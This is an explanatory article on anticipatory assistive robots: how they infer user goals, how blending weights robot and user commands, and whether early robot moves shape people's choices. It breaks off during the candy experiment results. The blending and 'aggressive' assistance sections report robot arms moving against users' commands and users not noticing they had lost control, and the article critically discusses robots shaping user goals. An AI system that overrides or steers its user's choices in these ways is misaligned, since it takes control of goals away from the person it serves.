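# How anticipatory assistive robots affect what users choose and who sets the goal

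## What does it mean for a robot to help before it is asked?

An assistive robot helps a particular person, its user, reach a goal. Researchers work on wheelchairs that steer themselves through crowded rooms, arms that help people with motor impairments eat, and machines that coach older adults through rehabilitation after a stroke. Many of these robots wait for a command. Others use software to predict what the user will want next, based on where the user is looking or what the user did on earlier days, and start on it before the user asks. This is called anticipatory assistance. It saves time and spares the user from giving commands, but because the robot acts before the user has decided, its action can affect the decision.

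*Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making* (Newman, Biswas and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary robot barista. As a customer orders a smoothie, the robot tracks their gaze, forecasts the next ingredient and reaches for it early. When the forecast is right, the smoothie arrives sooner. But if the robot reaches for artificial banana flavouring while the customer is deciding on a real banana, the customer must also decide whether to correct the robot or accept the flavouring.

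Newman and colleagues hold that the customer's action now depends on the robot's, whatever the customer does. That seems too broad. Influence here means a difference between what a person does when the robot acts and what they would have done without it. A customer who gives way ends up with a different smoothie, but one who insists on the banana gets the smoothie they were going to order anyway, with at most an added step. Nobody in the café can observe what the customer who gave way would have ordered if the arm had stayed still, so to an observer, giving way looks the same as a correct prediction by the robot.

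The researchers who proposed this thought experiment in 2020 went on to test the idea with a robot arm and bins of candy. Even without that test, the example gives reason to question the assumption, common in work on assistive robots, that the user decides what the robot is for.

### Autonomous in action, subordinate in goal

*Helping People Through Space and Time* (Newman, Aronson and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 200 papers on assistive robotics, states that assumption most clearly. It treats assistance as a way of looking at a robot, as autonomous in its actions and subordinate in its goal. It does not sort robots into assistive and non-assistive ones, since almost any robot helps somebody.

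In their small formal model, a user and a robot share an environment. The overall state consists of the robot's state, the user's state and the state of everything else, and each party can act to change it. In general, each party also has its own goal. Assistance is the special case in which the user alone sets both goals, so that there is a single shared goal *g*, and both act until *g* is true. The robot can choose its own means to *g*. This distinguishes it from a white cane, which controls neither its actions nor its goal, and from a conventional robot, whose designers give it full control over both.

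In this model, the robot may change the user's own state. The 2022 survey reasonably treats this as an advantage, since a headset that displays the best path for cleaning a room helps its wearer without touching any objects. But the user's goal presumably depends on the user's state of mind, so if the robot may act on that state, nothing in the model guarantees that *g* will stay the same while the robot works towards it. The definition specifies who is responsible for the goal, but not what causes the user to have it.

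The same survey sorts robots by when they act relative to the user's explicit commands. A reactive feeding arm moves on command, as when the user presses one button for food and another for water. A proactive arm predicts that the user will be thirsty after a few mouthfuls and reaches for the glass unprompted. Simultaneous assistance falls between these two. The user and robot act at the same time, and the robot continuously monitors the user for cues. Examples include a person and a robot carrying a table together, and an arm whose motion blends the user's joystick commands with its own.

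Reactive robots leave the user more control and can manage with simple models of the task, but the user has to do more of the work and may need a good deal of training to do it. Proactive robots spare the user this effort, but they depend on a model that can be wrong, and an arm that moves unexpectedly can alarm or even endanger the person next to it. Designers can combine the two approaches. The survey describes a smoothie-serving robot, a real counterpart of the imaginary barista, that moves towards the ingredient the customer will most likely request but does not grasp it until an explicit command arrives. Waiting for the command keeps the robot from adding the wrong ingredient, but the customer can still see which one it moved towards.

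Newman and colleagues write that systems that act ahead of commands "may even be able to influence future user behavior in unforeseen ways", which raises the question of who controls the setting of the task goal. They give this only one sentence, in their section on timing, and don't estimate how large the effect might be or explain how it would come about. The concession is awkward for the survey because its definition of assistance gives the user sole responsibility for the goal, while this sentence allows that the user's control over the goal may be in doubt when a robot acts before a command.

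### When nobody gives the robot a goal

We can classify early help by its timing or by what the robot knows when it acts. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, classify it by whether the robot knows the user's goal and the user's policy, which is the rule the user follows to reach a goal. A robot that knows both can plan its part and predict how the user will do the rest. Removing these two pieces of information one at a time gives three levels.

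| Level | Name | Goal | User's policy | Where it is realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Reactive assistance | Given | Given | Manufacturing with a fixed order of steps, or with no user present |
| L1 | Collaborative proactive assistance | Given | Missing | Repetitive industrial work such as multi-step assembly |
| L2 | Unprompted proactive assistance | Missing | Missing | Homes and other unstructured settings |

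At L1 the robot is given the task, for example which piece of furniture it is assembling with the user, and has to infer from the user's behaviour so far whether this user attaches the legs first or last. At L2 it has only the current state of the house and a history of what has happened there, and is not told that there is any furniture to assemble.

Patel and Chernova concentrate on L2 because it is the only case in which the robot relieves the user of the work of delegating. That relief is a real attraction. They cite research on domestic labour in which the ideal helper notices what needs doing and does it unasked, and a user study in which people preferred a robot that learned their habits by watching to one they had to instruct constantly.

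An L2 robot must also select the task, which no L0 or L1 robot does. It first needs a set of possible goals, which nobody supplies. Patel and Chernova point out that it is unclear what counts as a goal here, since picking up an apple and making breakfast could both qualify, and that no earlier system generates its own set of goals. The robot must then work out which of these goals the user has now or will have later. Finally, it must decide whether to act, when, and which part to leave to the user. Patel and Chernova contrast predicting the task in this way with the usual methods for aligning chatbots with human values, which compare different ways of carrying out a task that somebody has already assigned.

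In Patel and Chernova's framework, the robot has no ends of its own. Its objective is the user's net value, which is the value to the user of the goals that get completed minus the cost of the actions taken to complete them. "Choosing the task" may therefore be too strong a phrase where the user already has a definite goal and just hasn't mentioned it. In that case, one could fairly say that the robot discovers the task. However, an L2 robot may also act towards goals that the user has not yet begun to pursue. Sometimes the user will not yet want anything in particular for dinner, and a robot that takes the fish out of the freezer at noon helps to create a preference. Patel and Chernova acknowledge, in discussing earlier methods, that a robot's own actions influence which goals the user later forms.

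The levels also depend on how finely one describes the goal. If the barista's goal is to make a smoothie, the customer has given it and the robot is at L1. If the goal is to make this smoothie, with a real banana in it, the robot has not been given a key part of the goal and is at L2. A helpful robot is therefore selecting goals more often when one counts more of the outcome as part of the goal.

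### Anticipation and proactivity

Roboticists have used the words "anticipation" and "proactivity" both for predicting what a person will do and for getting the person to do something else. Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu (2024), in *Anticipation and Proactivity*, try to distinguish the two. They define an anticipatory robot as one that predicts the person's next actions, accepts them and prepares for them. A proactive robot also predicts those actions, but it does not accept them and prompts the person to act in a better or safer way.

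The researchers built an anticipatory robot, a proactive robot and a reactive robot, and tested them with 24 volunteers. Each volunteer carried an object towards a robot about five metres away, with at least four possible routes around the obstacles. The reactive robot headed for where the volunteer's hand was. The anticipatory robot headed for where it predicted the hand would be 2.5 seconds later. When the proactive robot detected that a volunteer had set out on a needlessly long route, it pointed out the shorter one and asked which the volunteer preferred.

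Afterwards the volunteers rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the robot was only reacting to them. The ratings differed significantly between every pair of behaviours, though only narrowly between the reactive and the anticipatory robot (p = 0.048). It is not very surprising that people could pick out the proactive robot, since it asked them a question. This robot was trying to change only the route, and the goal was a handover throughout. Proactivity in this sense therefore need not affect the goal, though a robot could use the same method to try to change one.

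Few other authors distinguish proactive from anticipatory robots as Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu do. Newman and colleagues, in the 2022 survey, count a robot as proactive if it acts before a command, which covers both categories. *Two ways to make your robot proactive* (Buyukgoz, Grosinger and colleagues, 2022) applies the word both to a robot that opens a door you are about to walk through and to one that recommends an umbrella because rain is forecast. Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu would call the first of these anticipatory. Their usage is closer to that of organisational psychology, where, as Kraus et al. (2022) report, proactivity means taking the initiative to change a situation. Patel and Chernova, who complain that both words have been used loosely, tie proactivity to missing information. Three of these groups would call a robot proactive if it lays the table at the usual hour without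 being told, while Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu would call it anticipatory.

A robot can influence people without being proactive in the narrow sense, because that definition concerns what its designers built it to do. Some robots are designed to steer people. In the experiments for *Visual Proactivity* (2026), visual cues led participants to go along with the robot's intended action without speech. The barista is designed only to prepare for what it predicts, which makes it an example of anticipation, but its preparation may still lead the customer to take the flavouring.

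### Four things that can shift, and three ways to set a goal

To say that a robot "changes what people want" runs together at least four different effects:

1. The present choice. The customer takes the flavouring on this occasion.
2. The way a task is done. The goal stays fixed and the user reaches it by other steps, as when a volunteer takes the shorter route to the same handover.
3. Later requests. The customer comes back next week and asks for the flavouring, or no longer asks for anything because the robot usually gets there first.
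4. The preference itself. The customer used to rank real banana above flavouring and now ranks them the other way round.

Evidence for one of these effects is rarely evidence for another. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a case of the second effect alone. Its robots choose actions that steer a person into situations where the person's next move reveals their goal. If the method works as intended, the person moves differently but keeps the same goal.

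A robot can also change what people choose without changing their tastes. Patel and Chernova imagine a busy person who always makes a quick breakfast of scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. A robot takes over the toast and hash browns, and the person uses the spare time to make a vegetable omelette. The robot has changed what this person sets out to cook, but perhaps not their tastes, since they may always have preferred omelettes and lacked the time. The customer who accepts the flavouring may similarly be in a hurry, or reluctant to make a fuss. Later requests are harder to interpret. Repeated orders for flavouring could reflect a new taste, a habit, or the discovery that this is what the machine does most smoothly.

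"Setting the goal", too, can mean different things. A person can name a goal by stating or selecting it, as with the button for water. Someone or something can shape a goal by affecting which one the user comes to have. And a person can have the last word, which is the power to stop, correct or undo what the robot does. The 2022 definition makes the user solely responsible for the goal, and it is natural to read this as covering all three. In the barista example, the customer names the ingredient and has the last word, since they can refuse the wrong one, but the robot has helped shape the goal.

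Feeling in control is different from all three. *Control Without Control* (2026) draws on two studies of assistive robots that respond to users without explicit commands. In one study, 11 of 15 relevant comments from participants described feeling in control when the robot appeared to respond to their actions and internal state; in the other, 13 of 15 did. One participant said that the robot "seems to understand me". These participants were reporting something real about the interaction, and a robot that adjusts when its user objects does leave the user some of the last word. But a robot can seem responsive even when it has shaped what the user was responding to.

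At L2 the robot acts without any request from the user, who can still overrule it, but only with extra effort. Someone who comes home to find the table laid for dinner can still eat on the sofa, but now has a table to clear. Patel and Chernova count this undoing as a burden the robot has imposed. A tired user may well eat at the table because it is less trouble.

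## How does a robot guess the goal, and when does its guess take over?

A robot that acts before its user asks has to estimate what the user wants, a step roboticists call goal inference. It also needs an arbitration rule, which sets how much weight its commands get relative to the user's. Either can fail without the other. A robotic arm may correctly infer which cup its user wants but still steer against the user's choice of route. If it infers the wrong cup, it does little harm as long as its commands get little weight.

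Much of the research concerns robot arms that a person steers with a joystick or by moving their own body. Steering these arms is slow and awkward, so help can benefit users a good deal. Because the user and the robot move the same arm at the same time, designers have to specify exactly how much the robot may do based on its guess about the user's goal.

### Turning movements into probabilities

Suppose a user is steering a robot arm towards one of two cups. The robot starts with a list of possible goals, here the two cups, and a probability for each. If nothing favours either cup, both get 50%. Each time the user moves, the robot calculates, for each cup, how likely that movement would be if the user wanted that cup. It then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each cup's probability by the matching likelihood and rescaling the results so that they add up to 100%.

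Suppose the user nudges the joystick in a way that is three times as likely when they want the left cup as when they want the right. The odds for the left cup go from 1:1 to 3:1, or a probability of 75%. A second nudge of the same kind makes the odds 9:1, or 90%. A nudge that is three times as likely when the user wants the right cup would bring the probability back down to 75%. Two small movements are therefore enough to raise the robot's estimate from 50% to 90%, without the user saying anything.

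The phrase "three times likelier" is doing most of the work here, and the number has to come from a model of how people steer. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, offer one. They assume that every path has a cost, such as its length, that users roughly try to keep the cost down, and that a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. In the simplest version of their model, the probability of a goal G, given the path so far, is proportional to

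P(G) × exp(−[C(path so far) + C(cheapest way on to G) − C(cheapest way from the start to G)])

where P(G) is the starting probability and C is the cost. The expression in square brackets measures the detour. It is the extra cost of having come this way to G, even if the user makes the rest of the trip perfectly. If the detour to the right cup exceeds the detour to the left cup by about 1.1 units of cost, the path is three times likelier for the left cup, because e to the power 1.1 is about 3.

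Dragan and Srinivasa compared this method with what they call amnesic prediction, which ignores the path and picks the object nearest to where the user is pointing now. They used paths that eight people had produced while steering a real arm, always towards the farther of two objects. The method that uses the path predicted the right object for a significantly larger share of each path. These targets put the amnesic method at a disadvantage, and the researchers estimate that a fair mix of near and far targets would have raised its success rate by almost 0.5, though it would still have done worse.

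The model fails when people's steering doesn't match its assumptions. Some participants moved one joint of the arm at a time, which made the arm easier for them to control but did not fit a model based on path length. The model also has difficulty when one cup stands directly behind another, because a small wobble on the way counts more heavily against the nearer cup and the robot predicts the farther one. A robot's 90% estimate for the left cup is therefore reliable only if the user steers roughly as the designer expected.

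### Looking before asking

A joystick gives the robot no information until the user starts to push it. Eye gaze can give an earlier signal. *Predicting user intent through eye gaze for shared autonomy* points out that people handling objects look at the one they want before they start to move.

Huang and Mutlu (2016), in *Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, used this signal in a smoothie-serving robot. Like the robot described earlier, it waited for a request before grasping anything. They trained the predictor on 276 recorded exchanges in which one person asked another for sandwich ingredients. Its inputs were how often the person asking had glanced at each ingredient, how long the first glance lasted, how long they had looked in total, and which ingredient they had looked at last. On these recordings, it predicted the right ingredient 76% of the time, about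 1.8 seconds before the spoken request.

Accuracy dropped with a live robot. The analysis covered 24 participants, who each ordered five fruits, one at a time, from a menu of 12. The robot correctly predicted the request in 55.83% of 120 cases, compared with roughly 8% to 12.5% for random guessing. Some misses had little to do with the predictor. In eight cases the participant had not looked at any fruit on the menu before asking, perhaps because they had already decided, and in another 18 they had looked only at fruits they didn't request. The eye tracker identified the right item in only 81% of checks.

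The robot still saved time, taking 6.3 seconds on average to grasp the requested fruit, compared with 8.8 seconds for a version that waited for the request. When the prediction was right, it saved 3.4 seconds. Even a wrong prediction saved about 1.4 seconds on average, partly because the wrong fruit was often next to the right one, so the arm had already covered most of the distance.

Huang and Mutlu's software gave each prediction a confidence score. Above 0.36, the robot planned a movement. Above 0.43, it carried out part of the plan, moving further when the score was higher. Predictions could move the arm but never triggered the grasp.

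The accuracy figure may include choices that the robot influenced. The experiment counted a prediction as correct if it matched the later request, but the arm was often already moving before the request. One participant said the robot went for whatever they were looking at "before I even made a decision". If that person then asked for the fruit the arm was approaching, the experiment would have counted the prediction as correct. Live accuracy was well below accuracy on recordings, so nothing suggests that this happened often, but the experiment could not have detected it. Newman, Biswas and colleagues found further limits of gaze prediction in 2020.

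### The efficiency case for anticipation

A robot can also predict from repetition. In *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency* (Hoffman and Breazeal, 2007), people built carts with a simulated robot in a video-game factory. The person brought parts to a workbench, and the robot fetched the tool to join them. One version of the robot waited to see which tool the parts required. The other counted how often each tool had been needed after each stage of assembly, turned the counts into probabilities, and compared the expected time for fetching a tool early with the expected time for waiting.

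In tests with a simulated partner who always brought the cart's body after its floor, waiting was the robot's best option for the first four rounds, and fetching the welder in advance was better from the fifth. If the partner brought the body only 70% of the time, waiting stayed the best option for 12 rounds. The switch also depended on the designers' estimate of how long the person would take to bring the next part. With a high estimate, the robot acted on its predictions from the first round, and with a very low one, it behaved just like the robot that waited.

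The comparison of building times included 27 people, who each built ten carts with either an anticipatory robot or a reactive one. People's fastest carts were built significantly faster with the anticipatory robot. Average times over the ten carts were also better, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. People rated how much the anticipatory robot contributed to the fluency of the work at 5.7 out of 7, against 4.1 for the reactive robot, and its apparent commitment to the team at 5.0, against 2.8. They spent no less of their time waiting for the anticipatory robot than the other group spent waiting for the reactive one.

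Hoffman and Breazeal attribute the weak average partly to the participants' curiosity. Several noticed that the robot's behaviour had changed and tried different building orders to find out what it was doing, which slowed the robot's learning. The method assumed that people would act in roughly the same way each time, but its predictions led some participants to vary their actions.

Both sets of efficiency results are early and come from small samples. One study used a robot that existed only on a screen, and neither system had anything like current software for interpreting images or language. The results show that anticipation can save a few seconds on short, repetitive tasks and that many people like it. Eight of Huang and Mutlu's participants volunteered that they preferred the anticipatory robot. Two preferred the one that waited, and one of them called the early movement "freaky". Neither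 robot had to work out what the person was ultimately trying to make. The product was a smoothie in one study and a cart in the other, and the robot predicted only the next item.

### Blending two commands

Once a robot has a leading candidate for the goal, it can calculate the command that would take the arm there. Meanwhile the user is giving commands of their own. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, describe shared control as a weighted average of the two:

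u = (1 − a)h + a r

Here h is the user's command, r is the robot's, u is the command that the arm carries out, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The arm obeys the user when a = 0 and ignores them when a = 1. The weight normally rises with the robot's confidence in its prediction. The formula also covers many older systems. For example, some arms leave the user in control until the hand is near an object and then complete the grasp, which means that a jumps from 0 to 1.

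Under this formula, the arm can move against the user's command. Suppose the robot commands +1, towards the left cup, the user commands −1, towards the right cup, and a is 0.6. The arm then moves at 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × (+1) = +0.2, slowly towards the left cup while the user pushes towards the right one. To reverse it, the user would need a command more than 1.5 times as strong as the robot's, which is impossible if the joystick only goes to −1.

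The user's push is also evidence of which goal they want. Suppose the robot has reached 90% for the left cup, as in the earlier example, and the user now wants the right one. Suppose also that a equals the gap between the probabilities of the two leading goals. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this gap as its measure of confidence, though setting a equal to it is a simplification for this example. Each push towards the right cup is again three times as likely if the user wants that cup as it is if they want the left one.

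| User's push | Probability of left cup when the arm responds | Weight on the robot (a) | Arm's movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.8 | +0.6, towards the left cup |
| Second | 75% | 0.5 | 0, no movement |
| Third | 50% | 0 | −1, towards the right cup |

The user overrules the robot, but only on the third push, after the arm has moved some distance in the wrong direction and stalled. A user with only a mild preference for the right cup might not have pushed that many times.

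Dragan and Srinivasa prove in the 2012 paper that blending cannot trap the user in a position from which no input moves the arm, except in contrived cases, such as a robot that always exactly cancels the user's input. This is reassuring about stalls like the one in the second row, but less so about whether the arm goes to the right goal. An arm that ignores the user and drives steadily to the wrong cup also satisfies the theorem, because it is never stuck.

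In an experiment reported in the same paper, eight students tried to grasp the farther of two objects with a robot arm, which they steered by moving their own bodies in front of a camera. In some trials the researchers told the robot which object the student was after. In the others they had it predict the nearer object, so it was wrong until the student had clearly moved towards the farther one. A "timid" version of the robot gave more help as its confidence rose but never took full control, while an "aggressive" version took over completely once its confidence passed a threshold.

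Wrong predictions added about 30 seconds to a task, and aggressive help was much slower than timid help when the prediction was wrong. When the task was hard and the prediction was right, aggressive help was faster for every participant. Dragan and Srinivasa calculate that aggressive help is faster overall only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. The gaze predictor in the smoothie experiment was wrong in about 44%. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the gap suggests that a predictor accurate enough to justify moving an arm nearer to a fruit can still be far too inaccurate to justify taking control of the arm from its user.

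When the aggressive robot headed for the wrong object, as in the table, students quickly pushed against it, its confidence fell, and the arm began to follow them again. When the robot was right, other students followed its motion without realising that they were no longer in control. Some liked the timid version even where it was a little slower, because they felt more in control. Aggressive help also made people's goals somewhat harder to infer, because they steered less precisely when the robot controlled most of the motion.

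Dragan and Srinivasa conclude in the 2013 article that the weight should depend on the robot's confidence in itself, its confidence in the user, and who the user is. That seems right as far as it goes, but a robot can be confident in a wrong prediction, and then its confidence is the wrong thing to rely on. The user who most needs to override the robot may also be the one whose movements it interprets least accurately.

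### Keeping every goal in play

A robot that blends towards its single best guess has little to offer while it is unsure. At 50/50 the weight in the example above is zero, and the user gets no help at all, even if some movement would be useful whichever cup they want. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) describes a way round this. The robot doesn't pick a goal. For each movement it could make next, it works out the cost of making that movement and then finishing the task as well as possible, separately for every goal on its list. It averages these costs, weighting each by the probability of the goal, and makes the movement with the lowest average:

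expected cost of a movement = sum over all goals G of P(G) × (cost of making the movement now and then proceeding optimally to G)

The two cups show how this differs from blending. Suppose that the costs, in seconds, are as in the second and third columns.

| Next movement | Cost if the user wants the left cup | Cost if the user wants the right cup | Expected cost at 50% left | At 75% left | At 90% left |
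|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Forward | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Right | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.6 |

When the robot has no information about which cup the user wants, it moves forward, which brings the arm closer to both. At a 75% probability that the user wants the left cup, moving left and moving forward tie. At 90%, the robot goes left. The threshold at which the guess takes over follows from the penalties assigned to the robot's movements, so nobody has to set it separately. If turning back from the wrong cup carried a larger penalty, the robot would keep going forward for longer. The factory robot of 2007 similarly compared fetching a tool with waiting.

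"Hindsight" refers to a shortcut in which the calculation assumes the user's goal will become known immediately after the next movement. Strictly speaking, this assumption is false, and it means that the robot never has a reason to move just to find out what the user wants. The 2015 paper defends the shortcut on the grounds that it has performed about as well in other applications as methods that plan to gather information, and that a computer can evaluate it fast enough to respond to a user in real time.

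Designers also have to decide whether the robot should assume that the user will keep steering or will leave it to finish the task alone. They must also choose what the robot should minimise. The table counts only seconds, and a robot that minimises only time will override the user whenever it estimates that doing so is quicker. A designer who wants it to defer therefore has to add a penalty for moving against the user's command. Hindsight optimisation handles uncertainty about the goal better than blending towards one guess, but it does not by itself give the user more authority.

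### What the designer's list leaves out

Both methods need a list of goals before they can start. In much of the work on shared control, designers draw up the list in advance, often as the positions of the objects within reach, and it doesn't change during the task. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) criticise this practice in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, arguing that no designer can foresee everything a person might want to do in a kitchen. A robot that predicts household routines can take its list from a record of earlier days, but then the list omits anything the user has not yet done.

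When the user's goal is missing from the list, the robot can become confident in the wrong goal. Suppose the user wants a sugar bowl just beyond the left cup, but the list contains only the cups. Two nudges to the left still give the left cup a probability of 90%. The probabilities across the list must add up to 100%, so evidence for the missing goal raises the probability of the listed goal that most resembles it. The robot does not detect that a goal is missing, and with blending, its confidence gives it more control over the arm. Leaving a goal off the list amounts to giving it a starting probability of zero, which no later evidence can raise because Bayes' rule works by multiplication.

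How much this restricts the user depends on the arbitration rule. If a stays low, the user can steer to the sugar bowl without help, so the list only limits what they get help with. If a is high, the arm keeps pulling towards a cup, and the list limits what they can obtain. The user still names the goal with the joystick, but only from a list that someone else wrote and that the user may never have seen.

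The starting probabilities raise a milder form of the same problem. If the designer starts the left cup at 90% because most people choose it, a user who wants the right cup needs two clear movements to make the odds even. Users with unusual tastes have to work harder than others to get the same help.

### Users who change their minds

The two-cup calculation also assumed that the user wants the same cup throughout, so every nudge to the left keeps counting as evidence, however long ago it was. After five of them the odds are 243:1, and a user who then changes their mind has to make five nudges to the right to return to even odds.

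One remedy, used in a 2018 method by Jain and Argall, is to allow for a change of goal at every step. If the robot assumes a 10% chance that the user has switched cups since the last movement, a probability of 90% for the left cup drops to 82% before the next movement arrives. One nudge towards the right cup then lowers it to 60%, rather than the 75% it would reach without that assumption. But the assumption also makes the robot less sure of the goal when the user hasn't changed their mind.

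Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, argue that this isn't enough for longer tasks, where the robot must also work out which of the user's past actions still matter. Somebody who has prepared lettuce and chopped vegetables for a salad, then decides to make a stew, can still use the chopped vegetables. A robot with a short memory forgets about them, while one that remembers everything looks for a recipe that includes the lettuce too.

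The method uses a bank of known recipes and many possible ways to make each one. The robot keeps several subsets of the user's past actions, each of which could belong to a single recipe, and adds every new action to all of them. If no subset still fits any recipe, the robot concludes that the goal has changed. It then builds new subsets, discarding first the actions that few recipes share, and plans a few steps ahead.

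The robot plans its actions to find out the user's new goal as well as to help. It prioritizes jobs that most of the remaining recipes require. Since no action can happen twice in this setting, the user has to do the more distinctive jobs, and these reveal which recipe they have in mind. Like the goal-revealing robots mentioned earlier, this one learns the user's goal by changing how they do the task.

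Ghose and colleagues tested the method on 30 recipes. A simulated person could start with any recipe and switch to any other, which gives 870 pairs of goals, and they averaged the results over three trials. They simulated people who never changed their minds, people who changed them once at random, and people who also had a 10% chance of making a mistake at each step. When the simulated person switched recipes, the new method settled on the right one sooner than Jain and Argall's and wasted fewer steps. When nobody switched, both methods made their last wrong guess at about the midpoint of the task.

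The only test with a physical robot was more a demonstration than an experiment. Its single user, one of the researchers, began making a berry smoothie and then switched to a fruit parfait. The robot had already fetched yogurt and a glass. It detected the switch when the user put the yogurt in the glass instead of the blender, and then fetched oatmeal. Jain and Argall's method did not recover until the final step. The robot's method has other limits, which its designers acknowledge. It requires a complete list of goals, the person and the robot must take turns, and neither may wait or repeat an action.

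The simulation also can't show whether the robot influences people's goals, because the simulated people changed their minds at random, whatever the robot did. A real cook might switch from a smoothie to a parfait because the robot has just put a glass in front of them. The method would detect the switch and start helping with the parfait, but it would not distinguish a cook who had a new idea from one who had responded to the robot.

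Chen and colleagues tested goal changes during shared control by asking 12 participants to steer a robot arm to items of stationery on a desk. In some trials the participants kept one goal, in some an audio prompt told them to switch partway, and in others they had to go back and forth as an indecisive person might. The researchers compared steering without help, standard blending, and a new method that adds physical guidance to blending. This guidance makes the arm move more sluggishly when the user departs from the direction the robot has inferred, and it pulls the user in that direction when the robot is confident.

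Standard blending shortened the tasks but did not noticeably reduce disagreement, measured as the difference in direction between the user's commands and the robot's. When participants wavered between goals, disagreement was higher with blending than with no help. The added guidance reduced disagreement significantly, and 10 of the 12 participants preferred the version that included it.

The researchers interpret the lower disagreement as better mutual understanding, and participants did report that they could understand the robot's cues. But the measure falls whenever the two commands come closer together, regardless of which one changed. The guided version also did well on a questionnaire item about whether participants had adjusted their steering in response to the robot's cues. Adjusting probably did them no harm in this study, because the experimenters had assigned the goals. At home,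 where no experimenter assigns the goal, a low disagreement score could equally mean that the robot had guessed the user's goal correctly or that the user had given in.

### Goals that nobody listed in advance

In September 2026, Fu and colleagues proposed a way to infer goals without a fixed list of possibilities. Their system uses a particle filter, a standard technique for tracking something hidden by updating a set of guesses. Each guess, or particle, is a possible goal, such as "open the oven", with a probability attached. Earlier methods update only the probabilities, but this system also replaces the guesses as the task goes on. Once the user has opened the oven, for example, it can add "put food in the oven" as a possible goal.

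The new guesses come from a large language model, which receives a description of the scene and a history of the goals the user has completed or rejected. The system queries the model many times in parallel and groups answers that mean the same thing. It stops when it estimates at least a 95% chance that another answer would repeat one it already has. Goals that came up more often get a higher starting probability.

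From there the method is Bayesian. The user's push on the joystick counts as evidence for a goal to the extent that it points the same way as the movement the robot would make for that goal. Three further rules limit the damage from a wrong guess:

- No goal's probability may exceed 95%. That corresponds to odds of 19:1, which three contrary nudges of the kind in the cup example would be enough to overturn.
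- If the user's push points away from what the robot would do for every goal on the list, the robot selects none of them and returns full control to the user. The user of the sugar bowl example would benefit from this rule, though only if the bowl lay in a different direction from the cups.
- The robot does not help at all until one goal passes 80%, and then a is only 0.1. The user alone opens and closes the gripper.

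If the robot commands +1 and the user commands −1, the combined command with a at 0.1 is −0.8, so the arm moves in the user's direction at four fifths of full speed. With a at 0.6, it moved in the robot's direction.

Twelve participants, with an average age of 22, used a joystick to do household tasks on a tabletop in three scenes. They worked without help, with the new system, and with two other recent systems. One of these, SAPS, blends the user's commands with those of a pretrained model that turns images and instructions into movements. Participants told SAPS their goal aloud. The other, CASPER, infers the goal from the user's steering and then carries out the whole task by itself. In the two scenes for which the researchers had prepared the assistive systems, the new system succeeded more often and finished sooner than SAPS or CASPER.

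In the third scene, which was new to every system, the new system reached a 100% success rate by the third attempt, against roughly 67% for SAPS. This comparison somewhat favors the new system, because participants repeated the scene only with that system, which uses their corrections to rewrite its skills. The new system was about as successful and as fast as steering unaided, but participants spent a smaller share of the time operating the joystick. Eleven of the 12 participants ranked it first, and the other preferred no help.

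Participants also complained about the rival systems, saying that SAPS "often resisted their inputs" and that CASPER "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". CASPER's interruptions came from wrong guesses combined with an arbitration rule that gives the robot full control based on a guess. The complaint about SAPS is more surprising, because participants had told it their goal and it did not have to infer anything. Telling a robot the goal does not determine how the arm should reach it, so the robot can still obstruct the user as much as one that has to guess.

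Users of this system still depend on a list of goals they didn't write. A language model now produces the list instead of the designers, and the procedure tends to drop any goal the model has proposed only once. The list will usually include ordinary uses of a sponge. Fu and colleagues give putting the sponge in the microwave, which is one way to disinfect it, as an example of a valid but unlikely goal. A person who wants to do this may have to steer the arm there alone.

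## Does a robot's early move change the choice a person is about to make?

It is hard to tell whether a robot has influenced a choice without knowing what the person was going to pick before it moved. Asking the person beforehand can change the intention it is meant to measure, a problem researchers call the observer's paradox. Someone who has just named an item may stick with it to be consistent, or may start to wonder why the experimenter wants to know.

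Newman and colleagues designed their 2020 candy experiment to find out which candy each participant was leaning towards without the participant noticing.

### Three bins of unfamiliar candy

Each participant sat across a table from a robot arm, with three bins of candy between them. Once the candy came into view, the participant had five seconds to look at it before three buttons lit up. They pressed one, the arm fetched the matching bin, and they took a candy to keep. Everyone did this three times. The first round was practice and the second was a baseline. In both, the arm stayed still until the participant pressed a button.

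For the third round, the researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups of 33. In the helpful group, the arm moved towards the bin the participant seemed most likely to choose, after the five seconds but before the buttons lit up. In the adverse group, it moved towards the bin they seemed least likely to choose. In the still-arm group, the arm did not move until the participant pressed a button, as before.

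The robot ranked the bins by tracking the participant's gaze. Its software divided the participant's view into four zones, one for each bin and one for the robot, and ignored time spent looking at the robot. It scored each bin by how much the participant had looked at it, with recent looks counting more than older ones. The bin with the highest score was the predicted favourite.

Newman and colleagues took several precautions against the observer's paradox. People look at things differently when they know they are wearing an eye tracker, so the researchers adapted one made for computer screens, which nobody has to wear. They advertised the study as a "handover game", which drew attention away from the early movement. Each participant saw that movement only once, so it was new to them. Participants could keep the candy, which gave them a reason to choose the one they wanted. Most did not know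 the brand, and its labels were intricate, so they had to look closely before choosing. For the third round, the researchers removed the flavours the participant had already picked and shuffled the positions. They did not ask participants to explain their choices until the experiment was over.

One of these precautions may have backfired, because some participants took the handover game literally and used their choices to test the robot's handovers. One chose a candy from each position because the arm seemed to have more trouble with the middle bin. Another picked the bin on the left to see the robot lift every box. Such choices are poor evidence of which candy a person prefers, and they could hardly have been predicted from gaze.

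### What people chose

In the second round, the software's first guess matched the participant's choice 44% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing (p = 0.025). The chosen bin was among its top two guesses 80% of the time, versus about 67% by chance. Gaze therefore predicted people's choices only weakly.

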